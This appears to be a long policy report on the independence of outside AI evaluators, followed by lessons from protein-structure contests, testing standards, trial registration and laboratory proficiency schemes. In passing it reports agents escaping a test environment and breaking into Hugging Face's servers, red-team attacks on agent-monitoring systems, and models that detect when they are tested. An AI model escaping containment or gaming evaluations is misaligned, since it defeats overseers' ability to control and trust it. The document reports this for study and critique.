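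The hardest pressure to detect comes from evaluators' wish to test a company's next model. A company may not invite back evaluators who annoy it. Even without a threat, an evaluator may soften a sentence without quite noticing why. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors who publish an unfavourable report have to ask whether they will stop getting business.

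### The AI Evaluator Forum and its standard

Evaluators have tried to deal with some of these problems together through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that launched in San Diego in late 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers at the launch from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The Forum also released AEF-1, its standard for evaluators' working conditions, at the launch. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard and that it covers independence, access and transparency, so evaluators helped to write the rules by which outsiders judge their independence.

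The most detailed criticism of its independence rules came a year later. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through their gaps:

| Subject | Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1 | How this could affect a result |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers | An evaluator may go easy on a future employer |
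| Ownership | Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor's control | A rival could push for harsh findings |
| Personal ties | The standard is lenient about family, friends and colleagues | An evaluator's relative may own shares in the company |
| Future access | The standard can't deal with it | An evaluator may fear losing access to the next model |
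| Donors | Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | A bad report could cost the evaluator's main funder money |

He combines the gaps in a hypothetical case. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to replace the ones he gave up.

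The case is extreme, but each tie in it is ordinary, and a standard that checks ties one at a time could miss their combined effect. Most of the gaps look easy to close. The Forum could add questions about job offers and donors' shareholdings without changing how anyone runs a test. But only the company can promise future access. It could sign a contract that guarantees an evaluator access to the next three models, whatever the evaluator reports about the first.

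AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, already goes further on ownership, though only for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, which would rule out control by a competitor as well as by the company under test. Evaluators should also have no other significant business with the companies, and no payment should depend on their findings. The letter also says that each company should bring in several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree, so that it could not just pick the most sympathetic one.

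### What SecureBio could do in four days

In practice, the access rules matter most for how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, disclosed that a developer had agreed to give it five business days for an evaluation but gave it four. AEF-1 says that evaluators often need 20.

Having four days instead of five probably cut SecureBio's testing time by more than a fifth. Suppose the team needed one day to get its tests running on the new model and another to check the results and write them up. It would then have had two days for testing instead of three, a third less. With 20 days, it would have had 18 days for testing, nine times as many as with four.

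Such a short test tends to make a model look safer than it is, because an evaluator who runs out of time for elicitation usually misses abilities rather than reporting ones the model lacks. If a model gave dangerous help within four days, that would be strong evidence of risk, but readers would learn much less if it didn't. Rushed checking can also cause the opposite mistake, such as counting a confident but useless answer as dangerous.

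This can happen even if the company doesn't want a weak test and only wants to release the model on schedule.

SecureBio's disclosure is useful because it lets readers discount a reassuring result, but it did not give SecureBio more time. The 20 days are guidance rather than a fixed minimum, and an evaluator that insists on them may lose the work to one that accepts four. If all the Forum's members refused to accept less than some minimum time, a company would have more trouble finding a replacement, though it could still hire a consultancy outside the Forum.

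### METR's ties to the industry

METR is the main test case for whether a donation-funded evaluator counts as independent. It says that its highest priority is to make accurate and impartial assessments, and that it will reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. CNBC reports that METR took no payment for investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

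Critics still question METR's independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they include David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who points to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. At least the link to investors is easy to confirm. On its website, METR thanks Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for their support. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led that round. The rule on METR's website would bar even a small donation from an Anthropic engineer, but it does not mention foundations whose founders have invested in the company.

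METR has published bad news about a company its donors have invested in, which is some reason to think that these ties haven't silenced it. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published similar findings about OpenAI. METR might still have been harsher without those donors, and nobody has compared its judgements with those of an equally skilled group that has no such links.

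### Accenture inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators usually test a finished or nearly finished model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let some work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do much the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes these "embedded" evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. This would deal with several of the problems above, since embedded evaluators wouldn't have to wait until a model is finished and then test it in four days.

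Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share, spread evenly, would be about $200 million a year, nearly three times METR's $71 million in commitments. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, which it justified by the urgency of the work. It said there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

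Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture launched a security product based on Claude in March and expected its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in the coming year.

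Accenture is not independent by the standard of the Forum's letter, published the same day as the announcement, because it has significant other business with Anthropic. It is far too large to depend on evaluation fees from one client, whereas losing access to a leading company could badly damage a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff. But the main problem is Accenture's consulting business. If it reported that Claude was unsafe, it would be warning customers about a product that its own consultants install. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict because it was both Enron's auditor and its consultant.

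Anthropic has said it will use other evaluators too. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Anthropic was also discussing a trial with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money. If METR and Accenture examined the same model with the same access, readers could see whether Accenture, which has a commercial interest, reached milder conclusions. METR has continued to review Anthropic's risk reports, most recently in November.

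### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and adds that the company said the misconduct went further. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. OpenAI also said it had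 never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised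 concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the three of mishandling. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe those secrets in public. But it could also use the same explanation to get rid of critics.

The dismissals could make outside evaluation harder even if OpenAI was justified. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outside groups. His account is the main evidence of this fear, and he is a party to the dispute. But employees who know that colleagues lost their jobs partly over contact with outsiders, and don't know which messages led to the dismissals, have reason to say less. To reduce the damage without revealing anything about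 the case, OpenAI could give staff written rules on what they may tell an evaluator and share those rules with evaluators.

Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. METR published its study of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks later, but the study covered the system as it stood in July, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI is pulling back. The terms of the new contracts will be better evidence, especially if they specify who can end them and whether evaluators may talk to staff without a manager present.

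### What the law requires

In the United States, outside evaluation still depends mostly on companies' promises. At the White House in late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". NPR reports that it includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC notes that it was still undecided who should fund these evaluators, how much access they should have and whom they should report to.

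The states have gone further than Congress. In September, California's governor signed two laws, one creating a framework for "independent verification organisations" and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps in the same direction. In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which would use the same kind of organisation nationwide. Fathom, which came up with the idea of these organisations, helped draft the bill, and OpenAI has backed the part that would use them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers the wider range of American plans from legislatures, the executive branch and AI companies.

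Europe has stronger powers over access. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, but mentions only programming interfaces (the channel through which ordinary customers use a model) and further technical means such as source code. Draft rules specify what those means include. Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomes the draft because it covers the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It argues that sending a model questions can't reveal some serious risks, and that clear rules would make long legal fights over access less likely.

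These powers are for evaluations by the Commission, so they don't help a nonprofit that wants to investigate a model on its own initiative. The AI Office is still working out what independence should mean for the evaluators companies hire under the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop planned for July on the independence and qualifications such evaluators need. The AI Office has since published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

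### Rival plans for independence

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the arrangement closest to current practice. A company's own staff assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can confirm or supplement either stage "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). This lets companies match the evaluator to the problem and protect their secrets. The concern about secrets is real. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. But a company that decides when an outside test is appropriate can skip one if the result would be awkward.

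AVERI wants something closer to a financial audit. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Under its plan, auditors would use secure access to private information to check a developer's safety claims and examine its practices. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This scale would make it hard to present four days of testing as a full audit. Companies would still need a reason to pay for the higher levels, which might come from a law, an insurer or a large customer.

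A third group of researchers needs no invitation because they test public products through ordinary accounts. They have no special access to lose, but they may break a company's terms of use. Their supporters want "safe harbours", which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports broad support for this at a workshop run by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Software security already has such protections, along with rewards for people who report faults. One speaker at the workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks that made models reveal personal information from their training data. Someone outside a large company might hesitate to try that without legal protection.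 Safe harbours cost little and would let many more people take part, but they can't help anyone study unreleased models.

Fathom's verification organisations would need a government licence and would test whether companies meet set safety criteria. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". If the government could withdraw licences, evaluators would have a reason to be strict. But Fathom describes its system as a marketplace, and if companies could choose among the licensed organisations, they would tend to prefer lenient ones. The regulator would have to check the evaluators' work often enough to catch lenient evaluations.

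Separating the choice of evaluator from the payment would remove more of the pressure. Suppose five developers each paid $20 million a year into a common fund, and a public body used the $100 million to assign evaluators to models. An evaluator that published a damning report on one developer would still get its next assignment, because the companies providing the money could not use it to reward or punish anyone. Businesses have shared the cost of inspection before. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect their boilers. That association became the first TÜV, now a large family of safety inspectors.

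For models that companies have not yet released, the strongest option looks like a common fund combined with a legal duty to give evaluators access, because the fund would not give them more time or access and the duty would not pay their salaries. Safe harbours would cover everyone who wants to test the public versions. The main thing that a fund and a legal duty can't supply is people to do the evaluations.

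### Are there enough experts without ties?

The practical objection to strict independence rules is that hardly anyone would qualify. The people who know best how frontier models behave often learned it by working for the companies that build them, and may still own shares in those companies. Philanthropists who made money from AI also fund much of the field. If a rule excluded everyone with such a link, the remaining evaluators might be too inexperienced to notice when a model was cheating on their tests. A reassuring report from them could do more harm than a report from a skilled evaluator with a known conflict of interest.

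This is a good argument against banning all ties, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. Suppose 100 people could lead a test of a particular company's new model. Sixty have some tie to the industry, but only 15 have worked for that company or a direct rival in the past two years, own shares in either, or are discussing a job with them. A ban on all ties would leave 40 people, while a ban on only these closer ties would leave 85, including 45 who could take part after disclosing their ties. The real numbers are unknown, and the Forum could usefully collect them, since the argument depends on them.

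The shortage also doesn't justify leaving most of Bak-Coleman's gaps open. Evaluators can declare job offers, past consulting and relatives' shares without losing their expertise, and an organisation can ask its donors what they own. Some donors might refuse to answer and take their money elsewhere. Losing that money would matter, but readers of the evaluator's reports would probably want to know about the refusal.

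Evaluation teams can also divide the work. Someone who used to work for a developer may be the best person to find the right prompts, while a subject specialist with no stake in the industry, like many of the academics who write benchmarks, could check the conclusions and decide what the report says. This takes more people for each evaluation, which a large consultancy or a government institute can manage more easily than a nonprofit like METR.

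## How did testing and reporting standards take hold in other sciences?

The idea that people with a stake in a result shouldn't judge it is old, and researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have followed it since 1994. People working in psychological testing, clinical trials and analytical laboratories found other ways to make results trustworthy, with mixed success.

### Blind tests of protein structure

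A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take years, so researchers have long tried to calculate shapes from amino acid sequences. Their claims were hard to check because someone who tests a program on a protein whose shape is already known can keep adjusting the program until it gives the right answer. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) to find out which methods worked.

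CASP takes advantage of the delay between solving a protein structure and publishing it. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have just solved or are about to solve, and the organisers ask them, in CASP's *Target Submission Form*, to hold each one back for at least four weeks. The organisers publish only the amino acid sequence. According to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), research groups typically have three weeks to submit a predicted shape, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Because the structure isn't public yet, it can't be in any program's training data.

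Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* calls the design double blind, because the predictors don't know the structures and the assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging. Assessors can't compete in the part of the contest they assess. The organisers publish every prediction and score. Under the rules of CASP (2026), groups that don't describe their methods aren't recognised by the assessors and can't give a talk at the conference.

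The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their experimental position. P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction scores 77.5 if it places 50% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all within 8. A score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. At about 90, the prediction is as close as experimental error normally allows anyone to check.

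NIGMS's *More Than 25 Years of Competition and Collaboration* (2021), published by the US institute that funded CASP, reports that average accuracy rose with every round. But *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper* reports that results had largely levelled off by 2014, after correcting for the growing number of known structures that programs could copy from. Progress then resumed, and in 2018, with the arrival of effective deep learning, the best scores for even the hardest proteins rose above 60. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 raised them to about 85. It scored above 90 on roughly two-thirds of all 96 targets, and other groups beat it on only four.

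It is hard to say how much of this CASP caused. Twenty years of blind testing did not prevent the plateau, and AlphaFold also needed deep learning and a public archive of experimental structures to train on. In *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, Moult told Chen that CASP showed some popular ideas to be "duds" that the field would otherwise have pursued for years. He also says DeepMind chose the problem because it offered a clear way to show whether the company had succeeded. Moult runs CASP, so he is not neutral, but his explanation of DeepMind's choice is plausible because the company entered even though the contest paid no prize money.

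CASP's effect on the credibility of claims is clearer. Nobody had to rely on DeepMind's own account of its results in 2020, because CASP assessed them independently. Some researchers said that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA as well, but in the 2024 round it usually did no better than older methods, and both did badly when no similar structure was already known.

### What CASP did after its main problem was solved

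CASP had reached saturation for single proteins. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) found almost no improvement between 2022 and 2024, probably because most predictions were already as close to the experimental structures as experimental error allowed. As with the physics problems in TheoPhysEval, good answers began to expose mistakes in the answer key. In 2024 an assessor used the predictions to suggest corrections to three of the experimental structures.

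The organisers responded by shifting the 2026 round to problems that deep learning still handled badly, such as antibodies attached to their targets, RNA, drug molecules and proteins that switch between several shapes. When CASP asked laboratories for structures, it told them that, as a rule of thumb, a structure AlphaFold3 can model well is probably too easy.

Scores can fall when the questions get harder, even if methods improve, so CASP also compares new entries with public versions of AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 on the same proteins, much as SMART's developers did at TREC with old versions of their system. Laboratories had supplied 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds, but CASP says its narrower focus makes a good set of targets harder to assemble. In 2024 it obtained data from drug companies for the first time, including 208 protein–drug structures from Roche and 20 from Idorsia.

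CASP presented the results of its 2026 round in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report for Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including one for antibodies and other immune complexes. The team's software runs several prediction programs and selects the best of their answers. The report is based on information from the centre itself and gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether the winning predictions were accurate.

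CASP is well regarded, but its funding has been less secure. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024) records a grant of $638,990 for that year, in a project that began in 2012 and was due to end on 31 May 2025. CASP's website still names NIGMS as its sponsor, but the same line appears on its pages for older rounds, so it doesn't show that the grant was renewed. There seems to be no public record of what the 2026 round cost or who paid for it.

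At the 2024 rate, a two-year round of CASP costs about $1.3 million, less than 2% of the $71 million that donors committed to METR in six months of 2026. The cost is low partly because laboratories donate the questions and assessors donate their time. D3R, a similar contest for drug molecules, is no longer active, and CASP has covered some of the same problems since 2022.

DeepMind has dissolved the AlphaFold team, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported in August 2026. Moult doubts that this will matter much, because other groups have reproduced and extended the work. Some of that work depends on drug companies, which pay for OpenFold, an open alternative, to avoid relying on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Researchers in the field had shared their methods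 for decades, but the best method now belonged to a company, and they had to raise millions of dollars' worth of computing to keep up.

### How validity moved from the test to its use

Psychological test results can't be checked against a known correct answer. By the middle of the twentieth century, American schools, employers and clinics were using tests to make decisions, though publishers often offered little evidence of what the scores meant. The American Psychological Association (APA) set up a committee on test standards in 1950, which published its report in 1954. Kindel (2022) writes in *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* that the psychologist Lee Cronbach chaired the committee and was the report's lead author, and that the report is the basis for the modern idea of construct validity.

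The report distinguished four ways to show that a test was valid. Its scores could predict later performance or agree with another measure taken at the same time, or its questions could cover a representative sample of the subject. The fourth way, construct validity, was for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Researchers had to show that scores matched the predictions of a theory of the trait.

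Two education bodies, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the group now called the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), issued recommendations of their own in 1955. AERA, APA and NCME's *History of the Standards* describes how a joint document replaced both sets in 1966 and was later revised. Over successive editions, the four kinds of validity merged into one idea. Since 1999 the Standards have treated validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a proposed use. The same test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

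A school that uses a reading test to decide which pupils need extra help needs evidence that low scorers struggle with reading, and preferably that the help works better for them than for others. If the school then uses the same scores to decide which teachers to dismiss, it needs evidence that differences between classes come from the teaching rather than from what pupils could already do at the start of the school year. Evidence for the first use provides almost no support for the second. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, the 2014 edition gave particular attention to accountability for how tests are used in education policy.

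Hardt's defence of AI benchmarks likewise supports using them to rank research methods, but not to decide whether a model is safe to release. Benchmark developers could state which uses their evidence supports, and anyone with a new use would have to supply the additional evidence it needs.

The groups that wrote the Standards have never enforced them. An APA ethics committee once suggested a seal of approval for tests, but later committees repeatedly declined to write enforceable rules. The California State Personnel Board's hiring manual describes the Standards as a frame of reference and leaves much to professional judgement.

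Courts provided some of the enforcement that testing standards lacked by ruling on how organisations used test scores. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required general ability tests for better-paid jobs. The tests excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that the tests predicted performance in those jobs. In *Debra P. v. Turlington*, federal courts stopped Florida from withholding diplomas on the basis of a test until the state could show that its schools had taught what the test covered.

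There is much less evidence that the Standards made tests better. Nobody seems to have compared tests that followed them with otherwise similar tests that didn't. The Standards clearly gave courts and test makers a shared vocabulary, but that doesn't show how many bad tests they prevented. The Standards also change slowly. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced who would revise the 2014 edition, and AERA and NCME were still inviting comments on the revision at a conference in 2026.

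### Registering trials before they start

Clinical trials had a problem that better tests couldn't solve: researchers could choose which results to publish. Suppose a company tests a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, such as pain, sleep and mood, and treats a result as significant if it would occur by chance one time in 20. The probability of at least one false success is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

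If a company measures several outcomes in a clinical trial and reports only the successful one, the published trial looks like good evidence. Registration guards against this by requiring researchers to name the trial and its main outcome publicly before they enrol anyone. Readers can then see whether a trial went unpublished or its main outcome changed.

The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many companies left trials out or gave few details. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children. That September a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish new trials only if the researchers had registered them at the start. The rule took effect in July 2005. Zarin, Tse and Ide counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October,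 a rise of 73%.

This is unusually good evidence that gatekeepers can change research practice, because the register had already existed for five years and no new federal law took effect that summer. The journals that mattered most to researchers' careers had simply stopped publishing unregistered trials. Congress added wider legal duties in 2007, including a duty to report some results.

More registrations don't necessarily mean more honest results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers registered their trials in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may have stopped researchers from choosing a favourable outcome after seeing the results. But ordinary heart treatment also improved over the period, which left less room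 for new treatments to show a benefit. The study can't separate these two explanations.

Registration also works only if someone compares the register with the paper. In 2015 and 2016 Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found discrepancies in 58 that were serious enough for a letter of correction. The journals published 23 of the letters. They had enforced registration, which an editor can check in a minute, far better than they had enforced agreement between the paper and the register.

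### What a checklist can do

Doctors also need to know how researchers ran a trial. A trial can be misleading if the doctor enrolling patients can tell which treatment the next one will get, because the doctor may steer healthier patients towards the new drug. Researchers prevent this by concealing the allocation, for example with a telephone service that reveals it only after the patient has joined. In the early 1990s many papers did not say whether the researchers had done this. In 1996 a group of trial specialists and editors published the CONSORT statement, a checklist of what a trial report should contain. The 2025 edition has 30 items.

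Journals decide for themselves whether to endorse CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials. A Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues (2012) combined 50 studies covering more than 16,000 trials. Endorsing journals appeared to do better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was in allocation concealment, which about 45% of trials in endorsing journals described adequately, compared with 22% in other journals.

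The comparison probably overstates CONSORT's effect, since journals that endorsed it may already have had better editors, and few of the studies adjusted for such differences. Even in endorsing journals, more than half of the trials still lacked the information, and often these journals did no more than mention CONSORT in their instructions to authors.

A reporting checklist can achieve little by itself. The journal PLOS ONE required a randomly chosen half of authors submitting animal studies to complete a checklist called ARRIVE. Hair, Macleod and Sena reported in 2019 that no paper in either group complied fully, and that the requirement clearly improved reporting on only one item, how the animals were housed and looked after. Authors filled in the checklist, but editors did not make them add the missing information before publication. AI conferences that ask authors whether they reported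 error bars should expect a similar result unless reviewers check the answers and act on them.

### One sample, many laboratories

A laboratory can measure the same blood sample ten times, get nearly the same number each time and still be wrong. Its instrument may always read high. Repetition reveals random error but not this kind of constant error, or bias:

result = true value + laboratory's bias + random error

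To find the bias, an organiser sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories. It assigns the sample a value, ideally from a more accurate reference method, and calculates a score for each laboratory:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / allowed spread

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. In the 1950s the statistician W. J. Youden recommended sending each laboratory two similar samples, because the pattern then helps show what went wrong. Suppose the assigned values are 10.0 and 12.0, and the allowed spread is 0.3:

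| Laboratory | First sample | Second sample | z scores | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1 | 11.9 | 0.3 and −0.3 | None |
| B | 11.0 | 13.1 | 3.3 and 3.7 | Reads high |
| C | 9.0 | 11.0 | −3.3 and −3.3 | Reads low |
| D | 11.0 | 12.0 | 3.3 and 0 | A single mistake |

B and C should recalibrate their instruments. D should look for a mix-up or a careless step, because recalibrating would spoil its good result.

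In 1947, Belk and Sunderman published results that showed American hospitals how much they needed such comparisons. They had sent identical samples to laboratories in Pennsylvania and received more unsatisfactory answers than satisfactory ones. Professional bodies set up voluntary schemes, and a 1967 law covered some laboratories. In 1988, Congress extended the rules to nearly all laboratories that test human samples, after newspapers reported that overworked staff had missed cancers on cervical smears. Under the regulations, which took effect in 1992, a laboratory typically receives five samples three times a year for each regulated test and must get at least 80% right. A laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose the right to run the test.

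Comparing laboratories' results helped to standardise the blood test that doctors use to monitor diabetes. In 1993 laboratories in an American survey reported values from about 4% to about 8% for the same sample, a range that runs from healthy to poorly controlled diabetes. Agreement improved only after specialists set up a programme that certified manufacturers' methods against a common reference. It improved so much that the survey's organisers cut the allowed error from 15% in 2007 to 6% by the mid-2010s.

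Laboratories usually know which samples are tests, and some give them extra care. Some laboratories have also sent test samples to another laboratory to compare answers, which US law forbids. When researchers have disguised test samples as ordinary patients' blood, laboratories have often done worse. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty with models that can detect when they are being tested, and disguising the test is the obvious remedy in both cases.

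AI evaluators have one advantage because they can give every participant an identical copy of a model, whereas blood samples deteriorate in the post. The government institutes that have run joint tests use much the same method. But evaluators seldom have an assigned value to check results against. If five groups measure how often a model cheats and one gets a much higher figure, they know that something differs but not who is right, since the four that agree may all be using the same faulty software.

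### Do gatekeepers explain the successes?

In each field, somebody could refuse something that the people doing the work wanted, although it often took a long time to get to that point:

| Field | What someone could refuse | First organised effort | When refusal became a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Recognition and a talk at CASP | 1994 | Early, but the threat is mild |
| Psychological tests | Permission to use a test for a given decision | 1954 | 1971, through the courts |
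| Clinical trials | Publication in a leading journal | 2000 | 2005 |
| Medical laboratories | The right to run a test | 1947 | 1992 for most laboratories |

Trial registration best fits the explanation that standards take hold when gatekeepers enforce them, because registrations jumped when the journals' rule took effect. CONSORT also supports this explanation, as a case where enforcement was weak. Most journals could insist on complete reports but seldom did, and a standard gains little from journals that don't check whether authors follow it.

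CASP fits this pattern less well. Its organisers can impose only small penalties, yet more than 100 groups take part because it gives them a believable ranking on questions nobody has seen, which they can't produce themselves. Registering trials gave drug companies no such reward and made failed trials harder to hide. Rules that could embarrass participants need someone with the power to refuse those who don't comply, though a voluntary scheme may be enough when participants hope to look good.

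If this is right, AI companies will readily enter blind contests of what their models can do. They will be slower to report how often their models deceive users or which settings produced a high score, and a voluntary checklist is unlikely to change that. AI companies don't need journals as medical researchers do, so a regulator or a large customer would have to refuse incomplete reports instead.

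Public embarrassment also helped standards take hold. The lawsuit over the antidepressant came three months before the journals' announcement, and the smear scandal came a year before the 1988 law. In both cases, specialists had worked out a remedy years earlier, so journals and lawmakers had one ready to adopt. This is a reason to develop AI evaluation standards now, even if nobody will enforce them yet.

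Four cases are weak evidence, especially when people remember them because their standards survived. Other fields may have had gatekeepers, scandals and well-designed checklists and still failed to establish lasting standards.

### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Apollo Research took its model of a maturing science from aviation. Early pilots mostly tried to get aircraft to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, manufacturers and governments began to agree on basic standards, helped by an American law in 1926 and the founding of an international aviation body in 1944. After about 1960, the standards were based on statistics, and regulators enforced them in more detail.

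Readers of Apollo's essay objected that aircraft are much easier to test. A few measurements, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and speed, describe most of the conditions an aircraft will meet. A language model may receive any request in any language, with any combination of documents and tools. Five conditions with ten settings each would give 100,000 combinations, while 30 features of a request, each either present or absent, would give more than a billion.

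Random sampling solves part of this problem. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that a bad outcome is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the sort of guarantee Apollo had in mind, would take about 30,000 tests. At $3 each, the price of a TheoPhysEval problem, that comes to $90,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But the guarantee covers only the kind of use the evaluator sampled. It doesn't hold if users find new uses for the model, or if an attacker searches for the rare request that makes it fail.

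Another objection was that safety evaluators often need to show that a model can't do something, which is harder than showing that an aircraft can fly at least a certain distance. One successful flight is good evidence of an aircraft's range, but a hundred failed attempts to get a model to help make a weapon may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. One reader suggested relying less on such upper limits. Airlines keep an aircraft within the conditions it was designed for, since nobody can prove it safe in all conceivable conditions, and companies could similarly restrict where a model operates and what it can access. Apollo accepted that aircraft are simpler, but replied that evaluators should still try to cover most of the variation.

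The reader's suggestion makes sense for an agent that works inside one company's software. It helps less with a general chatbot, which is marketed for almost any use, and doesn't help with a model whose weights anyone can download and run without restrictions.

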